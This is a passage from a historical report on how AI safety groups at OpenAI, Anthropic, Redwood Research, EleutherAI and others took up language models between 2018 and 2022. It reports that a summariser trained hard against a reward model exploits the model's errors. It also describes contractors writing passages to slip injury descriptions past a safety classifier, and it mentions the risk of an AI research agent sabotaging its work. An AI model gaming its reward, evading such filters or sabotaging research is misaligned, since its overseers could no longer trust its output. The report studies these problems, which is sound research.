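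Ziegler and colleagues end the paper by presenting their work as a step towards debate and amplification. They thought language models were unlikely to be ready for the full version of either, but they started working with them anyway, which is what the agenda explanation predicts.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Irving left for DeepMind in October 2019 and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed most of the earlier problems and credited the work to "the OpenAI Reflection team". They collected comparisons in large batches instead of live, trained the labellers carefully, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. This was clearly an improvement, although the tasks are not quite comparable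 because labellers were again choosing between two texts instead of four.

The team used models of the GPT-3 type with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People chose the smaller model's summaries over those by Reddit users 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, it was about 65 percent even after a correction for its longer summaries. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

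Doubling the size of the reward model improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percent, while doubling the number of comparisons improved it by about 1.1 percent. People who wanted better human feedback thus had their own reason to want bigger models. The researchers also trained some models harder than others to maximize the reward. The summaries improved up to a point and then got worse, until a higher predicted reward went with a summary that people liked less. This happened because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a system trained hard enough to maximize its reward will exploit its errors.

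This was no longer work that a university group could easily afford. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days, whereas an Atari agent in 2017 had needed about one day. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labour. Stiennon et al. thanked four colleagues for training the underlying models, and others for computing infrastructure and fast low-level code.

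Christiano thought the result was about ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which became a separate team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's best-known result, InstructGPT, which was made from GPT-3 in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The other two steps were those of RLHF, for which the contractors ranked several answers to each prompt. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Most came from customers who were trying out earlier versions through OpenAI's website, so the team depended on the company having a product.

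Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when the original's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when both were prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve on tests of social bias. Most of the preference ratings came from contractors who had also supplied the training data, although a separate group who had supplied none liked InstructGPT about as much.

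### Two forecasts that were wrong

Christiano later admitted that his schedule for the language work was about 2.5 times too optimistic. The published record roughly fits, since a project he had hoped to finish in about a year took a little over two. The delay was partly because the team had to build its tools while others were building GPT-2.

His other, larger mistake was to expect debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family. He now thinks he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. In 2022, Irving told Filan that he had still not built the full system, with long debates over many rounds, and that he now thought the human judge needed to be able to ask questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out how a company might one day use debate to argue that an AI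 research agent will not sabotage its work. The company would have to show that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its job can tolerate some errors. The paper lists research problems that people would have to solve before the argument became convincing.

Believing that scale would eventually work was not enough reason to start in 2018, since a researcher who accurately forecast the scale needed might sensibly have waited. Christiano has said that the best argument against the value of his early work is that most of the follow-up to RLHF did not work well on GPT-3, so he could have left it until later and worked on methods that do better with small models. The mistaken belief that fairly little scale would be enough helped make 2018 seem like the right time to start.

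### When the other subteams moved

Foresight was the next team to publish on language models, with its scaling laws in January 2020. Measured by first papers on language models, it moved about four months after Reflection, although it had begun developing the idea during the work on GPT-2. In a May 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez described his team as mostly former physicists who wanted to understand machine learning, not just set records. One of the team's earlier projects had looked for a way to predict how many computers can usefully work on a training task at once, and had compared tasks as different as recognising handwritten digits and playing Dota.

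It is debatable whether this was safety research, since a capability team could have published the same measurements and would have had good reason to. Hernandez answered that better predictions make an organisation both safer and more capable. This report counts Foresight as a safety team because OpenAI made it part of the safety group, but its move to language models differed from Reflection's in that it did not change how any model behaved towards people.

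Clarity was still working on image models in the middle of 2020, more than a year after GPT-2 came out. In March 2020, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a neural network by studying the connections between its neurons. Its example was InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Later that year, Olah (2020) spoke for the "OpenAI Clarity Team" in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, which was also about image networks. He compared the task to reading a computer program in which variables have names like "is_curve", "is_dog" and "is_wheel" but nobody knows how the program calculates them. He said one has to understand the neurons first and then the weights that connect them.

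The Robustness team's move to language models is the hardest to put a date on. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Hernandez mentioned a team that worked on safe exploration, one of the topics Irving had assigned to Robustness. He illustrated the problem with a cleaning robot and a vase, much as *Concrete Problems* had. This suggests that the team was still concerned with agents in May 2020, but it doesn't show which systems the team was using in its experiments or when its members took up language models.

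### Why the dates differ

By mid-2020, Reflection had been working on language models for about two years, Foresight for perhaps a year, and Clarity not at all. Closeness to the models can't explain that difference. Clarity's researchers worked at the company that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had every opportunity to see what the models could do before outsiders did, but they kept working with photographs. A simple engineering explanation fails too, because another OpenAI subteam had built tools for fine-tuning language models by 2019.

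The teams' research agendas explain much better which teams moved to language models. Reflection wanted people and machines to discuss difficult questions, and said so in print in May 2018. Clarity wanted to identify what single neurons do, which is often visible in image networks, where a neuron may respond to curves, cars or floppy ears. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that such networks were "maybe a good place to start". Research on safe exploration needs a system that explores its environment, so a language model that writes summaries was not a suitable subject.

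This explanation fits Foresight less well, because its method did not require conversation and it could have measured scaling in image models or games. OpenAI's growing interest in GPT-2 is a more natural explanation for its choice, along with the practical advantages that text is plentiful and it is easy to measure how well a model predicts it. Closeness to the GPT-2 work and belief in scaling may both have influenced the team.

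Other differences between the teams could have produced the same order. Clarity had spent years on tools and skills for image networks, and would have had to abandon some of them. People also choose their teams, so the researchers who cared most about language may have ended up in Reflection. Individual belief is also hard to rule out, even though the teams shared an employer. Irving was unusually sure about language, and by the time he arrived at DeepMind he had a memo arguing for scaling language models. But that memo dates from about a year after he started the team, and his written reasons from 2018 are about what debate requires, with little about how capable larger models would become.

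Closeness and engineering still mattered. Reflection wanted a better language model in 2018 and then helped to build one, which few other groups in the world could have done. In 2019 an academic team outside OpenAI trained a summariser on human ratings of about 2,500 summaries, so a small version of the experiment did not require a large laboratory, but reaching the results of 2020 did. Within OpenAI, the method that a team had already chosen best explains when it moved, though this judgment rests on only four subteams, one of them barely documented. Olah and several colleagues turned to language models in 2021, after they had left for Anthropic.

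## 2020 to 2023: GPT-3 and researchers outside the large laboratories

In January 2020, OpenAI's Foresight team published its measurements of how language models improve with size. Until then, outsiders who believed in scaling had mostly argued from intuition and a few examples. The measurements gave them a formula, and GPT-3 followed four months later. Their response is a good test of the belief explanation, because many of them believed strongly in scaling but had very little computing power.

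### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word. This is the physicist Jared Kaplan, not the Kaplan who studied communications firms.) They measured each model's loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss followed a power law:

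L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how one cuts text into tokens. The formula applies when people divide the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. Similar formulas exist for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095. Each holds only when nothing else is in short supply.

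Suppose a model has a loss of 3, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. The loss falls to 2.67, and the typical probability rises to nearly 7 percent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute, since 0.89 to the sixth power is about a half.

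An eleven percent improvement for ten times the money is small, but people were impressed by how regular the improvement was. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 made little difference to the loss. Anyone with enough money could buy a predictable improvement without having a new idea. These results put numbers on the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues did not assert the strong form, and they said it was still unknown whether a lower loss made models better at useful tasks.

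The formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero even though some of what people write is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict one another at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.) They thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. It also treats scaling laws as local fits to data, since the slope can differ between ranges.

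In their acknowledgements, Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Olah therefore knew about the scaling laws at least as early as the public did, but he still spent the rest of 2020 working on image networks. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, so early news of the results also reached a few people outside OpenAI.

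### GPT-3 and its readers

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used it to test whether a large enough model could pick up a task from its prompt, without fine-tuning or any other change to its parameters. A user might write a few English words with their French translations, then add another English word for the model to translate. The prompt could usually fit 10 to 100 examples.

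On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5 out of 100 without examples and 85 with several, compared with 55 for GPT-2. On a set of trivia questions, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3 to 71.2 percent, higher than the best fine-tuned systems under the same conditions. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and add three-digit numbers. It was still poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and at some reading tests.

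GPT-3 also let more people do experiments. Fine-tuning a model usually required its parameters and thousands of examples, whereas prompting required only access to the model. In June 2020 OpenAI began to let selected outsiders use GPT-3 over the internet, so a philosopher with an account could run an experiment that would previously have taken an engineering team.

GPT-3 astonished Branwen because he had expected the scaling curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he estimated that training it cost roughly $5 million, which is a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a government. He also thought few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, but that forecast soon proved wrong.

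The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" within days of its announcement. nostalgebraist was already interested in language models, had written about them at length, and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. A long argument followed. In *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist objected mainly to the excitement about learning from prompts, because a few days spent preparing a proper dataset usually gave better results. Although the average score rose steadily with model size, the scores on many individual tasks were flat or erratic, unlike the smooth curve for the loss.

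Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, answered that OpenAI had predicted scaling up GPT-2 would bring more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. Another commenter pointed to arithmetic, which the small models could not do and the largest could. If abilities can appear suddenly, a flat curve for small models is little evidence of what the next model will do. nostalgebraist took the same unevenness as a reason to expect little from prompting.

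So they disagreed about whether learning from prompts would keep improving with size, but hardly disagreed about whether the loss would. One commenter said GPT-3 had raised their confidence that people could go on scaling language models from 60 to 90 percent, but had raised their probability of transformative AI within five years only from about 20 to 30 percent. nostalgebraist later reread the post and thought it had held up well. The enthusiasts were closer to the truth on the practical question, since people now routinely give instructions to one general model instead of building a dataset for every task. But much of that is due to fine-tuning with human feedback, which GPT-3 did not have.

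### The July 2020 argument about safety research

In late July, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, drew a more alarming conclusion in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* He described an overhang as a period when people can already build transformative AI but haven't noticed. He feared that the world was in one, and that GPT-3 would lead companies like Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

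Branwen replied with his account of why DeepMind would not follow OpenAI. Jones then wrote that a lot of AI safety work increasingly looked as if it would "help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe", while people were building a different and more ordinary kind. He added that he was in no position to be too critical, because "AI anxiety" had first appeared in his own diary less than eight weeks earlier, on 3 June 2020, beside a link to Branwen's newsletter.

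Another commenter listed reasons why a sensible researcher might stay put:

- The researcher may think that aligning prosaic AGI is hopeless, and so work on the possibility that AGI takes much longer, even if that is unlikely.
- Retraining is costly. It might reduce someone's productivity to, say, 0.6 of its former level for a long time.
- Researchers disagree about how likely prosaic AGI is.
- There may be no obvious project to join, which matters more to people who are less inclined to start their own.

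Only one of these reasons is a doubt about scaling, so a theorist who kept working on theory in 2020 may have agreed with Jones about GPT-3 and still had three good reasons not to move to language models.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the need to retrain could matter. Suppose a year of a theorist's present work is worth 1 if AGI requires new ideas and nothing if it doesn't, while a year of work on language models is worth 0.6 if AGI is prosaic and nothing otherwise. Switching makes sense only if the probability of prosaic AGI is above 62.5 percent. Christiano had argued in 2016, however, that work is about ten times as valuable if AI arrives soon. If prosaic AGI would also arrive early, the threshold drops to about 14 percent. Two researchers who gave prosaic AGI the same 40 percent chance could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions. These valuations are crude, since hardly any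 research is worth nothing in the wrong scenario, but less extreme ones would not remove the disagreement.

Jones replied with the old story about the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there, and said he could never decide whether it was a warning or good advice. Someone else imagined a small safety organisation that had spent 2010 trying to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. It would probably have had early successes that led to no further progress. It might have attracted talent and used it well once deep learning succeeded, or it might have been ridiculed by 2015. This is a fair objection to the view that everyone should have moved sooner, because people who commit early to current methods will often choose the wrong ones.

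Jones was wrong about the timing. Nine months later, in a comment in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, he called his post "shrill" and said that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a good chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought one a hundred times larger was very unlikely. He had written down his belief in scaling language models and criticised others for studying the wrong kind of AI, but his own next study, published before this comment, was of scaling laws in the board game Hex, which is small enough for one person to study on a modest budget. He later went to Anthropic and answered questions about its hiring on the same forum.

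### Conviction without a laboratory

EleutherAI is the best evidence that belief in scaling alone could draw people to language models. Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started it in July 2020 as a chat group for volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. In 2019, as a student in Munich, Leahy had trained his own version of GPT-2 on computers that Google lent to researchers. He planned to release it but decided against it after discussing the risks with people at OpenAI. He had little money and no employer with a language model, yet he was working on large language models about a year before most outsiders.

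The volunteers assembled a large public collection of text, the Pile, and then released GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) in March 2021, GPT-J (6 billion) that June, and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) in February 2022. None of these models came near the size of GPT-3. The volunteers used Google's free programme again, and later machines from the cloud company CoreWeave. One of their arguments for releasing models was that safety researchers needed to look inside them, which OpenAI's service did not allow. But everybody else could use the models too, including people trying to make AI more capable.

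EleutherAI's move is hard to date because the group worked on language models from its first day, but mostly produced models and data for two years before safety research came later. Belief in scaling and engineering are also hard to separate in its case, since its members had no compute of their own and found some because they were determined to.

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, fits the agenda explanation better, because it needed a good enough model much more than a change of opinion. It studied factored cognition, a relative of Christiano's amplification in which people break a hard question into pieces and different workers answer the pieces without seeing the whole. Ought used people instead of machines in its early experiments because no available model could do the work. The method already consisted of written questions and answers, so Ought could replace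 people with a model when GPT-3 became available. It went on to build Elicit, a research assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers.

Owain Evans, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on agents before he worked on language. In 2017 he and his colleagues had a person block an Atari-playing agent's disastrous moves while it learned. In September 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you break a mirror. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that gets better at predicting human writing may also get better at reproducing human misconceptions.

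Lin, Hilton and Evans tested GPT-3 and EleutherAI's GPT-J without having to train either. In 2022 they also used a service that OpenAI sold to fine-tune GPT-3 to give a confidence level with its answers to arithmetic problems. Their reason for studying language models runs partly against the strong scaling hypothesis. If more scale fixed everything, there would have been less need for a test on which bigger models did worse. They only had to believe that these models would matter, which is a weaker belief and was fairly common by 2021.

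Belief in scaling helps explain Leahy's work in 2019 and EleutherAI's in 2020, but it explains much less about the others. Ought and Evans took up language models after GPT-3, when almost anyone who followed the field could see that the models had improved and outsiders were beginning to get access. If belief alone had been enough, we would expect more outsiders to have moved to language models in 2018 and 2019.

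### Redwood Research and FAR AI

Redwood Research started in Berkeley in 2021, and its first large project used language models. The researchers wanted a system that would continue a story without ever describing an injury to anyone in it. Fictional injuries, which pose little danger themselves, stood in for catastrophic actions that an AI must never take, even once in a million attempts.

GPT-Neo, from EleutherAI, wrote the continuations, and a separate network screened out any that seemed to contain an injury. Contractors labelled thousands of snippets of fan fiction to train the screening network, which then missed only two injuries in a test of 2,447 examples. Next, the contractors wrote passages meant to get injuries past the network, and the researchers trained it on the ones that succeeded. After this training, contractors using a special tool needed about 26 minutes to find another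 failure, up from 13. The researchers had aimed to make failures impossible, but contractors could still find them.

Redwood could have studied rare disasters in a driving simulator, since the research problem did not require conversation. Text was convenient because contractors could judge it without training, and someone else had already paid for a suitable model and released it for free. The engineering explanation therefore accounts for Redwood's choice of system better than the agenda explanation.

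Redwood's next well-known result complicates this. In late 2022, Redwood's researchers and their collaborators traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". OpenAI had released that model in February 2019, and it runs on a laptop, so anybody with the right skills could have attempted the experiment more than three years earlier. But the field had lacked methods for such work and people who wanted to do it.

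Redwood also made retraining easier. In January 2022 it ran a three-week course in Berkeley that taught programmers and mathematicians to build and study transformers. The course was too short to make anyone an expert, but three weeks of study was a much less discouraging prospect than an "extended period" at 0.6 of one's usual productivity.

FAR AI, a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2022, two years after GPT-3, worked only partly on language models. Adam Gleave, who started it with Karl Berzins, had studied reinforcement learning as a doctoral student at CHAI. In the group's most famous early result, Gleave and his collaborators trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, more than 97 percent of the time by exploiting a blind spot. FAR AI also supported work on language models, including a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

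### The compute gap between universities and companies

Universities had much less computing power than companies throughout this period. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports evidence that companies and elite universities were pulling ahead of other universities in AI research, partly because of uneven access to compute. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, a 2023 survey of natural-language-processing (NLP) researchers, 62 percent of the 229 people who answered the relevant question had access to fewer than eight graphics processors (GPUs). Fifteen respondents had access to 85.6 percent of all the GPUs reported, or about 640 each, while everyone else averaged seven or eight. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that industry groups presenting at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reported hardware five times as powerful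 as other groups did.

The gap between universities and companies persists. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher surveyed in 2024 could use about four GPUs at once, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable models, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

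Four GPUs are enough to train some language models, but far too few to train GPT-3. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) shows that four good GPUs can train a billion-parameter model in 18 days, using one of EleutherAI's published recipes. The reinforcement learning for OpenAI's larger summariser of 2020 would have taken four processors about 80 days, if everything had worked the first time. Branwen's essay gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Four modern GPUs might together sustain half a petaflop per second, so that training would take them about 20 years, even if the model fitted into their memory.

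The engineering explanation accounts for some kinds of safety research well and others badly. A university group could not have trained GPT-3, but it could have fine-tuned a small model, studied GPT-2's internals, or written prompts for GPT-3 once it had an account. In the 2023 survey, researchers at small companies were among those who reported the fewest GPUs, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments, perhaps because researchers often choose questions that their hardware can handle.

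Lack of access does not seem to have been the main obstacle for safety researchers outside the laboratories. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 for anyone to download in November 2019, but only a few people experimented with it. Safety teams did not move to language models in large numbers until 2021. By then GPT-3 had gone on limited sale, EleutherAI had begun to release its models, and people had seen what GPT-3 could do. GPT-2 was a weak model, and outsiders could get access to a strong one only from 2020. The small response to GPT-2 suggests that access matters mainly when a model is capable enough to be worth using.

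Dan Hendrycks, who had built tests for language models at Berkeley, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that gives safety researchers free use of a shared GPU cluster. The center reports about 200 users. In its own survey, 70 percent of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its scope without the cluster. That figure may be inflated, because respondents presumably wanted to keep their free access to expensive hardware, and laboratories that got little out of the cluster may not have replied.

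Even if the 70 percent figure is accurate, it concerns the size of projects, not the choice of subject, since a laboratory has usually decided what to study before it applies for time on a cluster. The center dates from 2022, so its cluster can't have caused the moves of 2020 and 2021, though it probably let some later projects use much larger models.

### How many language researchers believed in scaling

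In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers about scaling in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. When asked to guess how many of their colleagues would agree, respondents guessed 47 percent on average, the largest error on any question in the survey.

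More than 72 percent of respondents thought the field paid too much attention to scale. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which people who favour scaling expect to become unnecessary. Yet 57 percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Many respondents evidently thought that scaling was producing progress but would not be enough.

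The 17 percent is probably a low estimate of how many expected a lot from scale. The statement covers *any* important problem and allows only *established* techniques, so anyone who thought enormous models would also need one or two new techniques would have had to disagree. The sample also has problems. The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the researchers the survey was aimed at, and 37 percent of them had heard about it on Twitter. 58 percent were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. Still, the sample would have to be very biased for the true share to be a majority.

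Most of these people worked on language, and many used large models, without believing the strong scaling hypothesis. They did not need to believe it, because language was already their subject. Belief could matter more for a safety researcher who had to give up other work to move to language models. Such a researcher might also be influenced by what others seemed to think. The survey shows that language researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling, so a safety researcher could have moved in 2022 because they mistakenly thought there was a consensus.

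### Newcomers and converts

By 2023 a much larger share of safety research was about language models. Existing researchers may have changed course, or new people may have arrived and started with language models. The distinction matters for the four explanations. Someone who entered the field in 2021 had no work on gridworlds to abandon and no need to retrain, and may have chosen language models simply because everyone was talking about them. Newcomers like this can change what a field studies even if nobody already in it changes their mind.

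No published count properly separates the two groups. The annual reviews of alignment research that a writer called Larks published until 2021 sort papers by organisation, and bibliometric studies sort them by topic. Neither follows individual authors from one subject to another. If the theorists had kept publishing at the same rate, the whole literature would have had to grow about 29-fold between 2020 and 2025 for growth alone to shrink the share of papers on agent foundations as much as *Whose Safety?* reports. If it grew less than that, some theorists must have stopped, although they might have left the field or published elsewhere instead of taking up language models.

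Some members of the new groups had already worked on AI safety. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's work on injuries, had been the first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, came from MIRI, and Gleave came from CHAI. Leahy and Jones were closer to being newcomers, as were many of the programmers who took Redwood's course. Outside the large laboratories, Ought and Evans are the clearest cases of established safety researchers who moved to language models, though Ought's research question stayed almost the same.

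Other researchers started in language research and then took up safety. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the 2022 survey, was already a well-known language researcher at New York University when he began working on alignment, and he continued to work with language models. Many others in his field were potential recruits. In the survey, 58 percent of language researchers said that AGI should be a significant concern for their field, and 36 percent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

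Newcomers of both kinds probably account for most of the growth in numbers after 2020, while people with earlier safety experience started a disproportionate share of the first projects. This judgment is based on a handful of well-documented groups and could easily miss many graduate students who changed their thesis topics without publicity. In 2022 Bowman began a sabbatical at Anthropic, which became the largest new employer of newcomers.

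## 2021 to 2022: OpenAI researchers leave and found Anthropic

A group of people who had just left OpenAI founded Anthropic early in 2021. Most of them had worked on GPT-3 or the scaling laws. By February 2022 the company had trained a range of language models, the largest slightly under a third the size of GPT-3, and had published three papers about the safety and inner workings of such models. This fast start is poor evidence about why safety teams take up language models, because most of these researchers had already taken them up at OpenAI.

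### The founders

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, counted seven people who moved over together. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, lists eight co-founders:

| Founder | Main work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research; human feedback, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy |
| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper |
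| Benjamin Mann | Second author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jared Kaplan | First author of the scaling-law paper |
| Sam McCandlish | Second author of the scaling-law paper |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability, with the Clarity team |
| Jack Clark | Policy |

Dario Amodei's job at OpenAI had covered both capability and safety. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* describes him as the company's former vice-president of research, and *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) describes him as its former head of AI safety. Some of his co-founders came to safety from capability work. Brown and Mann were best known for building a language model, whereas the Reflection team had been a safety team that needed one. Amodei said in early 2022, though, that all seven of the original group had been thinking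 about safety for years.

Waters and Kruppa traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei gave a milder account in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). The group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and wanted one that made every decision with that bet in mind. Neither account describes a disagreement about whether scaling works. OpenAI's leaders also believed in scaling, so that belief can't explain who left and who stayed.

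### Why they wanted large models

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems. It did not explain why safety research would need so much computing, but its staff gave several reasons over the following months.

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues argued in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that researchers who can work on a problem directly need a good excuse not to. Alignment researchers used to have one, because there was no general and capable AI to study, but now they could study large language models. Askell and colleagues shared the worry that far more capable AI would raise quite different problems, but thought the best preparation was to align current models first. If researchers kept failing at this, they would at least have found the hard parts and would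 have a good argument for more caution about scaling.

The Amodeis added that models of different sizes fail in different ways. Daniela Amodei said that a small model, asked the same question repeatedly, may drift into nonsense, while some larger ones give a false answer and then keep defending it, though she did not think they intended to deceive anyone. Dario Amodei was interested in abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. He thought studying these jumps in existing models might help people prepare for jumps in much more powerful ones.

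His belief in scaling fell short of the strong scaling hypothesis. He "mostly" held that scale is a central ingredient of whatever does produce AGI, along with reinforcement learning, images and the use of external tools. But he rejected the view that simply making a language model a thousand times bigger would produce AGI. Most people who write about chess online are amateurs, so a model that perfectly imitates the internet would not necessarily play like a champion. Training on next-word prediction also treats every word alike, even though two or three sentences may decide whether a mystery novel works.

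He later told Patel that in 2020, after GPT-3, he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to scale, and that he was surprised by how much further scaling went. This is a recollection, but people have little reason to invent their own mistakes, so one of the best-known believers in scaling apparently underestimated it in the year he left OpenAI.

The case for large models also suited a company that was raising money to train them, but the Amodeis qualified it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said that universities could do some safety research, including parts of interpretability, with little or no access to large models, and that Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations'.

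### An assistant made with a prompt

Askell and colleagues studied seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Training a transformer takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 1,440 petaflop/s-days, or 40 percent of what GPT-3 needed. Hardly any group outside the big companies could have trained a model that large in 2021, and Anthropic did it in its first year.

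The researchers wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and began with one of the simplest methods available. Two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all, and put these in front of whatever the user typed. They then tested the models on about 200 pairs of answers they had written, with one answer in each pair better than the other.

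The prompt helped the larger models more. Without it, larger models produced more toxic text, but with it, toxicity tended to fall with size. The large models also improved on the harm questions, even though none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. On TruthfulQA, where larger models had generally done worse, the prompt seemed to make the largest ones more accurate. It also had little downside for the large models. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, but the two largest wrote better code.

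These are modest tests. The researchers did not try to separate good intentions from ability, so a model could score higher just by knowing more. The models did best on the honesty questions, which the researchers found ironic, since the same models made things up in conversation. When contractors compared pairs of models about 6,000 times, the models' ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues blamed the contractors, who had little training and a reason to hurry. That may be right, but the ratings would also have leveled off if extra size had stopped mattering for everyday requests.

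A long prompt takes up space, and simply fine-tuning on it does something different. Given a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but doesn't expect to see 64 straight away. The researchers' solution, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to minimise

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ stands for the original model's predictions, p_θ for the copy's, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. The copy learns to behave without the prompt as the original behaved with it. On many of the tests this worked about as well as the prompt itself, though contractors preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time.

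The rest of the paper was groundwork for RLHF. Askell and colleagues compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained to tell better answers from worse ones. Learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. They also found that a reward model needs fewer human labels if it first trains on public judgments, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit or reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. In 2022, Anthropic went on to reinforcement learning and raised another $580 million, partly for "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

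### Interpretability turns to language

Of Anthropic's founders, Olah changed his subject the most. At OpenAI he had worked mainly on image networks, although a late project on "multimodal neurons" examined a network trained on pictures and their captions. He was the contact for *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December 2021. In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out to do for language models what his earlier work had done for image networks, and they knew of no comparable project.

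They began with models far simpler than GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Their models had at most two layers, made up only of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. A model with no layers can only learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use a single earlier word to adjust its guess.

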